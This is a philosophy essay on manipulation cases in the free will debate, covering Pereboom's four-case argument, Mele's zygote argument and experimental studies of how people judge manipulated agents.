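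In Mele's story, the goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of the universe and its deterministic laws. She therefore assembles a zygote, or fertilised egg, that she knows will develop into Ernie, a man who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up to be rational, well informed and excellent at controlling himself. *Zygote Argument Remixed*, by John Martin Fischer, sets out the argument, which in simpler words is:

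1. Ernie never acts freely or bears moral responsibility for what he does, because of how Diana made his zygote in a world where determinism is true.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

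Compatibilists can answer each argument in two ways. The *soft-line* reply is that the manipulated person isn't free, because he fails to meet some condition of freedom that ordinary people can meet even if determinism is true. The *hard-line* reply is that he is free. According to De Marco and Cyr's survey *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024), some philosophers take a soft line on one case and a hard line on another.

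### Whether Plum and Ernie are free after all

In *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975), Frankfurt imagines a devil or neurologist who controls someone. If the controller produces each of the person's thoughts and movements as they occur, Frankfurt considers the person a puppet. But if the controller installs a stable character and then withdraws, leaving that character to determine how the person responds to whatever happens, Frankfurt sees no reason to deny that the person can act freely and be responsible for what he does.

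Ernie is in much the same position, and so is Plum in Case 2. In a passage that De Marco and Cyr quote, Frankfurt writes that how freely someone acts does not depend on "the origin of the conditions which lead him to choose". This general principle covers Case 1 too.

*Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) defends Frankfurt by pointing out that nobody controls the character they start with. A child's first free choices have to come from desires and habits she didn't choose. So if people can become free at all, it must be possible to act freely from a character one had no control over. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Ernie is unfree simply because he didn't make himself. It is less convincing when someone replaces an adult's character overnight, because the adult, unlike a small child, loses values she had worked out for herself.

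Michael McKenna, another hard-liner, starts with Case 4 and works back through Pereboom's series. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in Case 4. If there is no relevant difference between neighbouring cases, she should be just as undecided about Case 1. Pereboom replies that we shouldn't give our judgements about ordinary cases this priority. He thinks that people who find determinism harmless haven't faced up to what it implies, and he uses the neuroscientists to help them do so. But he accepts that a compatibilist who reacts differently to Case 1 isn't being irrational. His argument is therefore only as strong as the conviction that the button excuses Plum.

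### How a person came to have a motive

Soft-liners often appeal to the history of a person's motives. In a pair of cases from Mele, Chuck enjoys killing people, and years ago he deliberately rid himself of his scruples about cruelty. Sally is an exceptionally kind person until psychologists erase her values overnight and implant Chuck's. She wakes up surprised that she wants to kill her neighbour George. On reflection she sees nothing wrong with it, and she kills him that afternoon. Sally now has much the same values as Chuck and may reason just as well, but many people would blame only Chuck.

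On *bypassing views*, this is partly because Sally acquired her new values in a way that bypassed her capacities to assess, endorse and change them. Some philosophers take such views to imply that a person does not act freely on an attitude acquired through bypassing unless she arranged or agreed to the bypassing. De Marco (2021), in *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action*, rejects this simple version because it would make too much of everyday life unfree. Indigestion, for example, can affect what someone decides without engaging her judgement. Mele gives the example of Carl, who has given up snacks but sometimes has an urge to eat one. If a manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him an extra urge each day, and he gives in about one time in twenty, he seems as responsible for those snacks as for any others.

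Mele's own condition is therefore much narrower. A person does not act freely if all of these are true:

- For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
- She was responsible for having those values.
- Very recent bypassing, to which she did not consent and for which she is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed them, so that the action now attracts her.
- Because of the change, she either cannot bring herself to do otherwise or could do so only by relying on other new values.

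Sally meets this description, but Carl doesn't. Mara doesn't either, since nothing in her values ever ruled out buying a tonic. She may still be unfree, because Mele describes one way of being unfree and allows for others.

Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), require a person to have made the process that leads to her action her own by taking responsibility for it, whereas Mele's condition concerns what must not have happened to her. Sally took responsibility for her old way of making decisions but not for the one the psychologists gave her. Fischer defends this kind of positive condition in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021). Suppose lightning somehow assembled an adult who acted a moment later. Nothing has overturned her values, so Mele's condition doesn't count her as unfree, but she has had no time to take responsibility for anything.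 Pereboom objects that manipulators could also cause someone to take responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza agree, but don't regard this as a fatal problem.

De Marco asks how much bypassing it takes to make someone unfree. The answer may depend on how many attitudes change and by how much, how central they are to the person, and how easily she can resist or get rid of them. De Marco (2021) argues in *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion* that existing views also need revising to cover manipulators who remove attitudes. If the psychologists had erased only Sally's compassion, she might have killed George out of the dislike she had always felt for him. If our theory covered only how people acquire motives, we would find nothing wrong with hers.

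De Marco also considers how manipulated people might become free again. Suppose manipulators give Judith a strong desire to punch her friend but leave her other attitudes alone. She can judge the desire by standards that were already hers. De Marco suggests that if she decides to keep it, she can act on it freely. If she decides to get rid of it, she doesn't act on it freely until she has had a chance to weaken it or learn to resist it. This seems a sensible way to treat Mara's craving too. Sally's case is harder, because the values she would use to judge her new desires are themselves new.

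Bypassing views give no reason to call Mara unfree when Ben lies to her, because his lie works through her reasoning.

### The same motive by chance

De Marco and Cyr also describe Natalie, who starts out as kind as Sally did. One night an electromagnetic storm over her house changes her brain, and she wakes up with the same new values as Sally and kills her own neighbour. People who excuse Sally will probably excuse Natalie too. Bypassing views can explain why, since an accident can bypass someone's capacities just as a person can. But they can't explain why Ernie would be less free than Bernie, an identical man whose zygote formed in the usual way, because nothing ever bypassed Ernie's capacities.

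*Manipulator-focused views* do better with Ernie and worse with Natalie. On these views, as De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, explain, a manipulated person isn't fully responsible because he was subject to another agent's will. Markus Schlosser, for example, rejects the second premise of the zygote argument, since Diana rigged Ernie's zygote to produce a particular action and nobody rigged Bernie's. If determinism is true, the main positions give these verdicts about free will:

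| | Frankfurt | Bypassing views | Manipulator-focused views | Pereboom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally (psychologists) | Free | Not free | Not free | Not free |
| Natalie (a storm) | Free | Not free | Free | Not free |
| Ernie (a goddess) | Free | Free | Not fully free | Not free |
| Bernie (nobody) | Free | Free | Free | Not free |

Gideon Yaffe tries to explain why a manipulator would matter. In his example, someone raises a child in a dark room to make him docile, and would correct him if he began to rebel. Another child might end up in the same conditions through bad luck, but no one would be there to correct him. Yaffe concludes that the manipulated child has fewer lives open to him than the unlucky one. De Marco and Cyr object that a manipulator might die immediately after the manipulation, and that his death wouldn't seem to make the victim any freer.

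Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, thinks Yaffe is almost right. But he locates the loss in a relation between people rather than in a loss of options, because people don't normally choose between the characters they might have had. Ernie lacks what Garnett calls social autonomy, which means not being subject to other people's wills. It corresponds to freedom from control.

Getting someone to do something isn't enough to subject her to a foreign will, since parents, teachers and advisers do it all the time. On Garnett's account, a person isn't subjected if she can understand how the other means to influence her and wouldn't reject that intention if she knew of it. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to help him quit isn't subject to the hypnotist's will. Sally might thank the psychologists afterwards, but her gratitude doesn't count, because their control produced it. A person is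 more subject to someone's will the more strongly she would reject the intention, the more likely the influence makes the intended action, and the more specific the intention is.

Garnett uses this account to distinguish indoctrination from education. At his imaginary Indoctrination High, teachers instil rigid doctrines that their pupils will never question. At Enlightened College, teachers want their pupils to believe whatever turns out to be true and encourage them to revise what they have learned. These teachers control their pupils less, because their aim is less specific and they can't reliably predict what their pupils will come to believe. Ordinary indoctrinators have to close people's minds to control them for long. Diana can leave Ernie's mind open because she knows exactly how it will develop.

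On this account, Sally is subject to the psychologists' will, while Natalie is not subject to anyone's. That seems right about control, but Natalie has lost something too, since the storm removed the values she lived by. Garnett can accept this. He imagines a teacher who implants devices that generate pupils' beliefs at random. The pupils would be largely independent of the teacher's will, but their lives would go badly because they would be so irrational.

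The table therefore seems to combine two separate losses. Sally has lost her own values and her independence from other people. Natalie has lost only her values, Ernie lacks only the independence, and Bernie has lost neither. If each kind of soft-line view describes a different loss, we don't have to choose between them, though it remains open whether either loss takes away free will. Garnett thinks moral responsibility doesn't require social autonomy, so Ernie may deserve blame for what he does even though Diana makes him less free.

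### A teacher who tells Plum the truth

Suppose we replace the neuroscientists with a teacher who tells Plum only relevant truths. Just before Plum thinks about what to do, the teacher tells him that White has left him a fortune in her will and will be alone tonight. The teacher knows for certain that Plum will then decide to kill her, and that he wouldn't have decided this without being told. Earlier causes fix this decision as firmly as they do in Case 1, but few people would excuse Plum. Similarly, a burglar is no less to blame because someone truthfully told him that the owners were away.

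The argument therefore fails at its first premise. It might be stronger if it started from a version of Case 2 in which the teacher educates Plum from infancy so that he will kill White. If the lessons cover only how people profit from crime and never mention what victims suffer, we may well feel that the teacher has made Plum a murderer. But this curriculum fails the test for informing, because it leaves out facts that might have changed his mind. If the teacher covers the suffering as well and Plum still kills White, Plum seems responsible again.

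The second premise is easier to defend. The causes of Plum's decision are beyond his control whether they involve a button or a lesson, and someone who thinks only this matters will see no relevant difference between the cases. But unless Plum clearly isn't responsible in the first case, the premise can't show that he isn't responsible in Case 4. We could equally start from the judgment that the well-informed Plum is responsible, and the series would then support compatibilism.

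An incompatibilist can reply that the truth seems harmless only because it is a familiar cause. In Pereboom's view, as Gregg Caruso explains in *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, Plum could deserve blame only if he were the source of his decision, and he can't be if the distant past settled both what he would hear and how he would respond. This holds whether or not what he heard was true. He also wouldn't deserve praise if the teacher's truths had led him to give to charity, although Wolf thinks that someone determined by good reasons can still deserve it.

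This reply is consistent, but it rests on the original Case 1, and it looks weaker when that case is compared with ordinary news. Pereboom himself points out that people tend to behave worse after hearing that the home team lost, but are still agents. He uses this example to argue that Plum is still an agent after the neuroscientists press the button. But McKenna asks why the button should reduce Plum's freedom at all if it does no more than an unexpected remark might.

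De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, discusses a case from Xiaofei Liu in which random radio signals from a machine that nobody controls lead Plum to kill White. In a weak version of the case, the signals prompt him to see his situation in a certain way, as a friend's provoking words might. In a strong version, they suddenly replace his values, as the psychologists replaced Sally's. De Marco thinks that a defender of bypassing can call Plum responsible in the weak version and not in the strong one. Similarly, the teacher makes Plum aware of a reason and leaves him to weigh it as he usually does, while the button changes how he weighs his reasons. If he found out about the button, he would have grounds to distrust his decision, but if he found out why the teacher had mentioned the will, the fortune would still be just as large.

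We may be reacting to the manipulation itself in Case 1, rather than to determinism. Suppose there was a small chance that Plum would faint before he decided. The killing was then not guaranteed, but people who excused him before will probably still excuse him, as De Marco and Cyr observe of similar cases. Experiments by Chandra Sripada suggest that it matters to people whether a manipulator has corrupted the victim's information.

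Now suppose that the teacher lies, and White has left everything to a hospital. Plum is surely no less to blame, since he still killed her for money he believed he would inherit. Whether the teacher lies or tells the truth, Plum lacks free will if Pereboom is right and has it if most compatibilists are right. So this lie affects his free will no more than the truth does.

The lie does affect Plum's freedom from control. The lying teacher gets Plum to believe whatever will get White killed, and Plum would reject this plan if he knew of it, not least because he gains nothing by it. Determinism doesn't remove this difference between the lie and the truth, because the past and the laws of nature have no plans for him. The lie also thwarts his own aim of getting rich, which reduces his autonomy if autonomy requires some success in pursuing one's ends.

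The truthful teacher may also control Plum to some extent. If the teacher wants White dead and mentions the will for that reason, Plum might resent being used as a weapon, and on Garnett's account the teacher would be subjecting him to a foreign will. Garnett accepts that even rational arguments can do this, for example when someone forces a devout believer to listen to the case for atheism. But Plum would have wanted to know what the teacher told him, so he has less to object to than if the teacher had lied. He would normally have no objection to an adviser who reported the facts whichever choice they supported.

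### Less to blame

Patrick Todd (2011) thinks incompatibilists make their task needlessly hard by trying to show that manipulated people aren't responsible at all. He suggests that they need only show that manipulation *lessens* blame:

1. If Ernie is less to blame because of what Diana did, then people are less to blame if determinism is true.
2. If people are less to blame if determinism is true, then compatibilism is false.
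3. Ernie is less to blame because of what Diana did.
4. So compatibilism is false.

The third premise may appeal to people who still blame Ernie to some degree, but a hard-liner can reject it. A soft-liner can reject the first premise on the grounds that Diana's plan makes Ernie different from the rest of us. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reject the second, and they seem right to. Compatibilists claim that people can be responsible if determinism is true, but they needn't claim that determinism makes no difference to how responsible people are. In *Manipulation and mitigation*, Andrew Khoury responds with a parallel argument for compatibilism, which he thinks is just as strong as Todd's.

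Even if Todd's argument fails, he may be right that manipulation can reduce responsibility without removing it. Montminy and Tinney (2018) say that Plum is less to blame in Case 1 because the button makes it harder for him to do the right thing. This explanation depends on how hard it is for him, not on who made it hard. So if Mara stole money to buy the tonic, her craving would lessen her blame equally whether it came from Ben or from a prescription. The lie about White's will didn't make it harder for Plum to spare her, so it doesn't lessen his blame.

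## What people judge about freedom in cases of manipulation

The arguments about Plum, Sally and Ernie depend on how readers react to their stories. Philosophers usually consult their own reactions, which their theories may have shaped. Even those who agree that a manipulated person isn't free disagree about why he seems unfree. Many incompatibilists think we react to his not being the ultimate source of his choice, while many compatibilists think we assume that the manipulation has damaged his ability to choose. Researchers have tried to settle this by giving different versions of a story to large numbers of people.

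### Bill and Dr. Z

Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, recruited 240 people online. They all read about Bill, who sees Mrs. White, a woman he hates, jogging in the park. He thinks carefully about his desires and values, kills her, and wholeheartedly endorses what he has done. They also read about Dr. Z, an expert in indoctrination who wants Mrs. White dead. Dr. Z plans to take a baby from an orphanage and control the child's whole upbringing so that the child grows up determined to kill her. He has already raised five other children to kill other people, and it worked every time.

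Half the participants read that Dr. Z secretly raised Bill in this way. Of these, 36% agreed that Bill killed Mrs. White of his own free will. The others read that another family adopted Bill at the last minute and that he came to hate Mrs. White purely by chance. Of these, 91% agreed.

To find out why, Sripada asked for reactions to two more sets of statements. One set said that Bill had corrupted information: he acted on false information about Mrs. White, never learned why some actions are wrong, or didn't know of non-violent ways to act. The other set said that the killing conflicted with his "deep self", for example because it didn't reflect the kind of person he truly was.

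Sripada then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Suppose, with invented figures, that reading about Dr. Z's success makes people agree 3 points more strongly that Bill was misinformed. Suppose also that, among people who read the same version, each extra point of agreement goes with a free will rating half a point lower. Then the story lowers free will ratings by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 points through beliefs about Bill's information. If it lowers them by 2 points in total, 75% of the effect is indirect.

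In the real data, the two sets of statements together accounted for 82% of the effect, and the rest was small enough to be due to chance. So people who agreed about Bill's information and his deep self tended to agree about his free will too, whichever version they had read.

In a second study, another 120 people read the story in which Dr. Z had raised Bill, with an extra paragraph. Bill had learned about right and wrong and about various ways to live. He knew the truth about Mrs. White and wasn't acting on an irresistible impulse, but his core values permitted killing her. This time 66% agreed that he killed her of his own free will.

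These results bear more directly on Ben's lie than on his drug. The extra paragraph ruled out both false information and an irresistible impulse, so the rise from 36% to 66% doesn't by itself show which of the two mattered. But average agreement with the statements about corrupted information fell from 63% to 30%, while agreement with those about the deep self fell only from 38% to 32%. Sripada didn't ask how hard it was for Bill to resist his desire. No version described someone who knows all the facts, hates his craving and gives in to it, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does.

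Even the evidence about lies is indirect. The original story never mentions Dr. Z lying to Bill, so participants who thought Bill was misinformed had inferred or imagined it. Two of the three statements about information also describe much deeper ignorance than Mara's, since she knows right from wrong and knows that a migraine can be treated in other ways. Participants still judged the well-informed Bill less free than the Bill who never met Dr. Z. Answers about his deep self accounted for about 90% of that remaining difference, while the statement that he acted on false information, taken alone, accounted for about 16%.

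### Which judgement comes first

Mediation analysis can't easily show which of two judgements causes the other. People might first decide that Bill wasn't free and then express this by denying that he was a killer deep down. In *Outsourcing the deep self*, Björnsson raises this problem and another about the wording of Sripada's statements. Two of these were that Bill killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to" and that Dr. Z constrained him. Someone could accept both because Dr. Z caused the killing, without having any view about Bill's deep self.

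Björnsson repeated the first study with 301 people, leaving Dr. Z out of these statements. He also replaced a question about whether Bill was in control with one about whether Bill deserved punishment. This time, 43% of the effect on judgements of free will and responsibility was direct, meaning that neither Bill's information nor his deep self accounted for it.

Björnsson added a statement that factors outside Bill's control ultimately explained the killing. He then compared many possible orders of cause and effect. In those that best fitted the data, judgements about the deep self resulted from the other judgements rather than causing them, and the new statement played a large part in lowering Bill's perceived responsibility. Björnsson concludes that people excuse Bill largely for the reason incompatibilists give. When he reanalysed Sripada's data, he again found good evidence of a direct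 effect, although there the judgements followed the order Sripada had proposed.

But people were probably not reacting to determinism. The obvious factor outside Bill's control is Dr. Z, so someone who agreed with the new statement may have been objecting to another person's control over Bill, not to causes in general. Björnsson accepts that people may care about who intervened, or whether the intervention bypassed Bill's own capacities. Moti Gorin also points out that nothing in the story guarantees that Bill will kill.

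In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova defends a version of Sripada's explanation by arguing that the direct effect might come from imprecise measurement. Using simulated data, he confirmed that even if people's beliefs about Bill's deep self completely determined their verdicts, the analysis would leave part of the effect unexplained if a questionnaire recorded those beliefs only roughly. Björnsson's 43% therefore doesn't refute Sripada, but Cova's argument also makes Sripada's theory harder to test, because a direct effect of almost any size could be attributed to imprecise measurement.

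Cova therefore tested a different prediction. Other research suggests that people tend to think everyone is good deep down. If so, they should find it easier to believe that a manipulated person's good deeds come from his true self, and manipulation should make less difference to his responsibility for them. Cova gave 391 people either Sripada's longer story or the one without manipulation, and in half the cases Bill saved Mrs. White instead of killing her. He measured responsibility on a scale from −3 to 3, combining ratings of responsibility, praise or blame, and reward or punishment:

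| | Agreed he acted of his own free will | Average responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Killed her, raised to do so | 65% | 1.29 |
| Killed her, not manipulated | 95% | 2.61 |
| Saved her, raised to do so | 65% | 1.31 |
| Saved her, not manipulated | 96% | 1.44 |

Cova's prediction about responsibility was right, and the result resembles Wolf's view that someone determined to act well can still deserve credit. However, manipulation lowered judgements of free will just as much when Bill saved Mrs. White. Cova sets those judgements aside because he is interested in responsibility, but they suggest that many people don't use "free will" to mean whatever responsibility requires.

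He also tested a story like Mele's about Diana, in which a goddess creates a man, knowing for certain that he will kill his aunt for her money. Of the participants, 79% still agreed that he killed her of his own free will, compared with 97% when the goddess had no part in his birth. Participants also rated him less responsible when she created him, but not significantly less when she was certain he would kill than when she thought it 95% likely. This is further evidence that people object more to the goddess's involvement than to determinism.

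### Tourists and pigeons

In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) tested which part of a manipulator's involvement matters, if any does. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 participants and six stories. In one story, Cedric is having breakfast at an outdoor table in Manhattan. Something falls from a skyscraper into a cup of coffee, a businessman jumps up, and the table knocks Cedric backwards and he dies.

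The first experiment compared the two extremes. In one version, a tourist who wants Cedric dead drops a pill that makes the businessman desperate to kill someone. In the other, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut, and the businessman kills Cedric because he would rather do that than get scalded. Participants rated the businessman's responsibility from 1 to 7 by answering questions about causation, free will, moral responsibility and blame. Across the six stories, the average rating for characters in his position was 3.5 in the first version and 5.7 in the second.

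The other experiments added the tourist's features one at a time. These are the average ratings for the person in the businessman's position:

| Feature added | Without it | With it | Clear reduction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, not a pigeon, drops the nut | 2.8 | 2.8 | No |
| He drops it on purpose | 4.0 | 3.6 | No |
| He foresees that the businessman will jump up | 3.9 | 4.2 | No |
| He intends the businessman to jump up | 5.8 | 5.5 | Yes |
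| He also intends Cedric's death | 5.4 | 4.9 | Yes |
| He uses a drug instead of hot coffee | 5.4 | 3.6 | Yes |

We should compare the ratings only within each row, because the businessman's intentions also changed between experiments. In the first row, for instance, he knocks the table over by accident.

The drug had by far the largest effect. When the tourist used it, the average rating for free will alone was 2.8, compared with 5.2 when he only changed the businessman's surroundings. Murray and Lombrozo think this is because the drug bypasses the businessman's normal reasoning. They suggest that people hold someone less responsible when an outcome depends less reliably on his own desires and deliberation.

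Their results also cast doubt on the importance of the manipulator's intentions. Participants often held the *tourist* less responsible if the businessman meant to kill Cedric, even though the businessman acted later and so can't have manipulated the tourist. So when two people intend the same death, each may seem less responsible simply because the other shares the blame. Only bypassing affected the businessman's responsibility rating clearly more than his intentions affected the tourist's.

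Murray and Lombrozo think these results count against arguments like Pereboom's. Average responsibility ratings for characters who meant to kill fell below the middle of the scale only when the manipulator bypassed their reasoning. Determinism as such doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning, so the cases in which people withhold responsibility differ from ordinary life in a way that affects their judgments.

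Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's four cases in 2013. According to Murray and Lombrozo, ratings of responsibility and free will differed significantly among all four, and only direct manipulation by another person brought the average below the midpoint. A brain tumour that had the same effect on the man's desires lowered responsibility ratings significantly less. So people seem to care who or what caused a motive. By analogy, they might judge Mara less free if Ben drugged her than if she got her craving from a prescription, even though the craving is equally hard to resist in both cases.

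That remains a guess, because none of these researchers directly compared a deceived person, an addicted person and someone who learns the truth. The businessman's drug most resembles Ben's laced tonic, but it gives him a sudden urge rather than a craving he might have fought for years. The hot coffee changes his situation, as a threat or a price cut would. No manipulator in Murray and Lombrozo's experiments worked by lying or by telling the truth.

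### Suspecting manipulation and still feeling free

People may judge their own choices differently from those of a fictional killer. The psychologist Magda Osman and her colleagues asked people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States where they thought others used psychological tactics to manipulate them without their awareness. In an article for The Conversation (2023), Osman reports that about 45% of the examples people gave came from marketing and advertising, 19% from research and 7% from political campaigns.

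The researchers then turned such examples into scenarios and showed them to 1,230 people across eight studies. Participants rated how much unconscious manipulation each scenario involved and how much free choice remained. Osman expected people who saw more manipulation to see less free choice, but most of the studies found no reliable connection. The connection did appear when people vividly imagined themselves in the situation.

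Judgments about freedom also depended on the setting. According to Neuroscience News, people in one of Osman's studies thought they could still choose freely what to buy or whom to vote for, despite the tactics of advertisers and politicians, but that hypnotherapy and placebo treatments left them less conscious control. This fits better with people judging how well each method works than with them judging consent, since people usually seek out hypnotherapy, whereas nobody asks for subliminal advertising. Osman suggests that people doubt that advertisers' tricks work on them, or don't mind if a trick only affects which toothpaste they buy.

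The surveys can't show whether people are right to feel free, because people can't take into account an influence they don't notice. Magicians sometimes lay four cards in a row and ask a spectator to push one forward, knowing that the third from the left is the easiest to reach. When psychologists tested this trick, 52% of participants chose that card, about twice the rate expected by chance. They felt as free as those who chose a different card. This doesn't prove that they weren't free, since reaching for the nearest card is a good way to choose when nothing is at stake. But Mara's feeling of freedom when she buys the tonic is little evidence that Ben isn't steering her.

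### What such judgements can prove

A majority can be wrong about whether Bill is free. Alfred Mele doubts that people without philosophical training can tell us much about such complicated cases. He would prefer to ask people who have thought long and hard about free will but haven't decided whether it is compatible with determinism. Cova replies that moral responsibility comes from everyday practices such as blaming and punishing, and is not a technical idea. A philosopher whose concept of responsibility no longer fits those practices may therefore not be discussing what originally worried people.

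Ordinary judgements are most useful as a check on arguments that appeal to them. If someone claims that Bill obviously isn't free and attributes this to determinism, it matters that a majority of readers who were told he knew the truth and had no irresistible impulse judged him free. Sripada points out that an incompatibilist could instead defend the claim about Bill with a more general argument about determinism. But that argument would apply equally to people who haven't been manipulated, so the story about Dr. Z would add nothing to it.

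It is also unclear what the answers mean. Feltz found that emotionally stable people were more inclined to call manipulated agents free and responsible. A participant's temperament can't affect how free Bill is, so some participants must be mistaken or understand the question differently. Feltz (2015), in *Experimental philosophy of actual and counterfactual free will intuitions*, also found that people's beliefs about free will in the real world barely predicted what they said about an imaginary person whose action was determined. The correlation was 0.13, so one accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the other. In later experiments the correlation was still modest, between 0.22 and 0.35.

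Some people even ascribe free will to characters in a world where fate has settled what will happen. Feltz and Melissa Millan took this to show that these people ascribe free will no matter what. *Why compatibilist intuitions are not mistaken* replies that ascribing free will in such a world can be reasonable if the person is still the source of the action, and reports two studies that support this reply.

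The biggest limitation in applying these studies to Mara's case is what the researchers asked. Nearly all the stories are about killing, and most of the questions are about free will, control and blame, whereas Mara bought a tonic, which nobody blames her for. A participant who thinks Bill killed freely might still think that Dr. Z directed his life, so a high rating for free will doesn't show that people consider Bill free from Dr. Z's control.

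A better experiment would describe Mara making the same weekly purchase after a lie, a secret drug and an honest demonstration. It would also need to include Ben's honest mistake and the unlucky prescription, because without them a low rating for the lie might reflect only Mara's false belief, and a low rating for the drug only her craving. It would ask separately whether she could have refused, whether Ben directed her choice, and whether the choice reflected her own values and judgement. If people rated the lie and the honest mistake alike on everything except Ben's control, that would support treating freedom from control as a distinct part of what they mean by freedom.

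Even if people's answers are consistent, they might rest on a false picture of the mind. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that we call someone manipulated when we trace her action back to another person's free will, which we imagine as a cause with no causes of its own. He thinks no such cause exists, so he doubts that there is a precise line between manipulating people and advising them.

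Byrnes may be right about how people picture the will, but the distinction between Ben's lie and his honest demonstration doesn't depend on that picture. Whatever caused Ben to act, only the demonstration makes Mara's belief depend on whether the tonic works.
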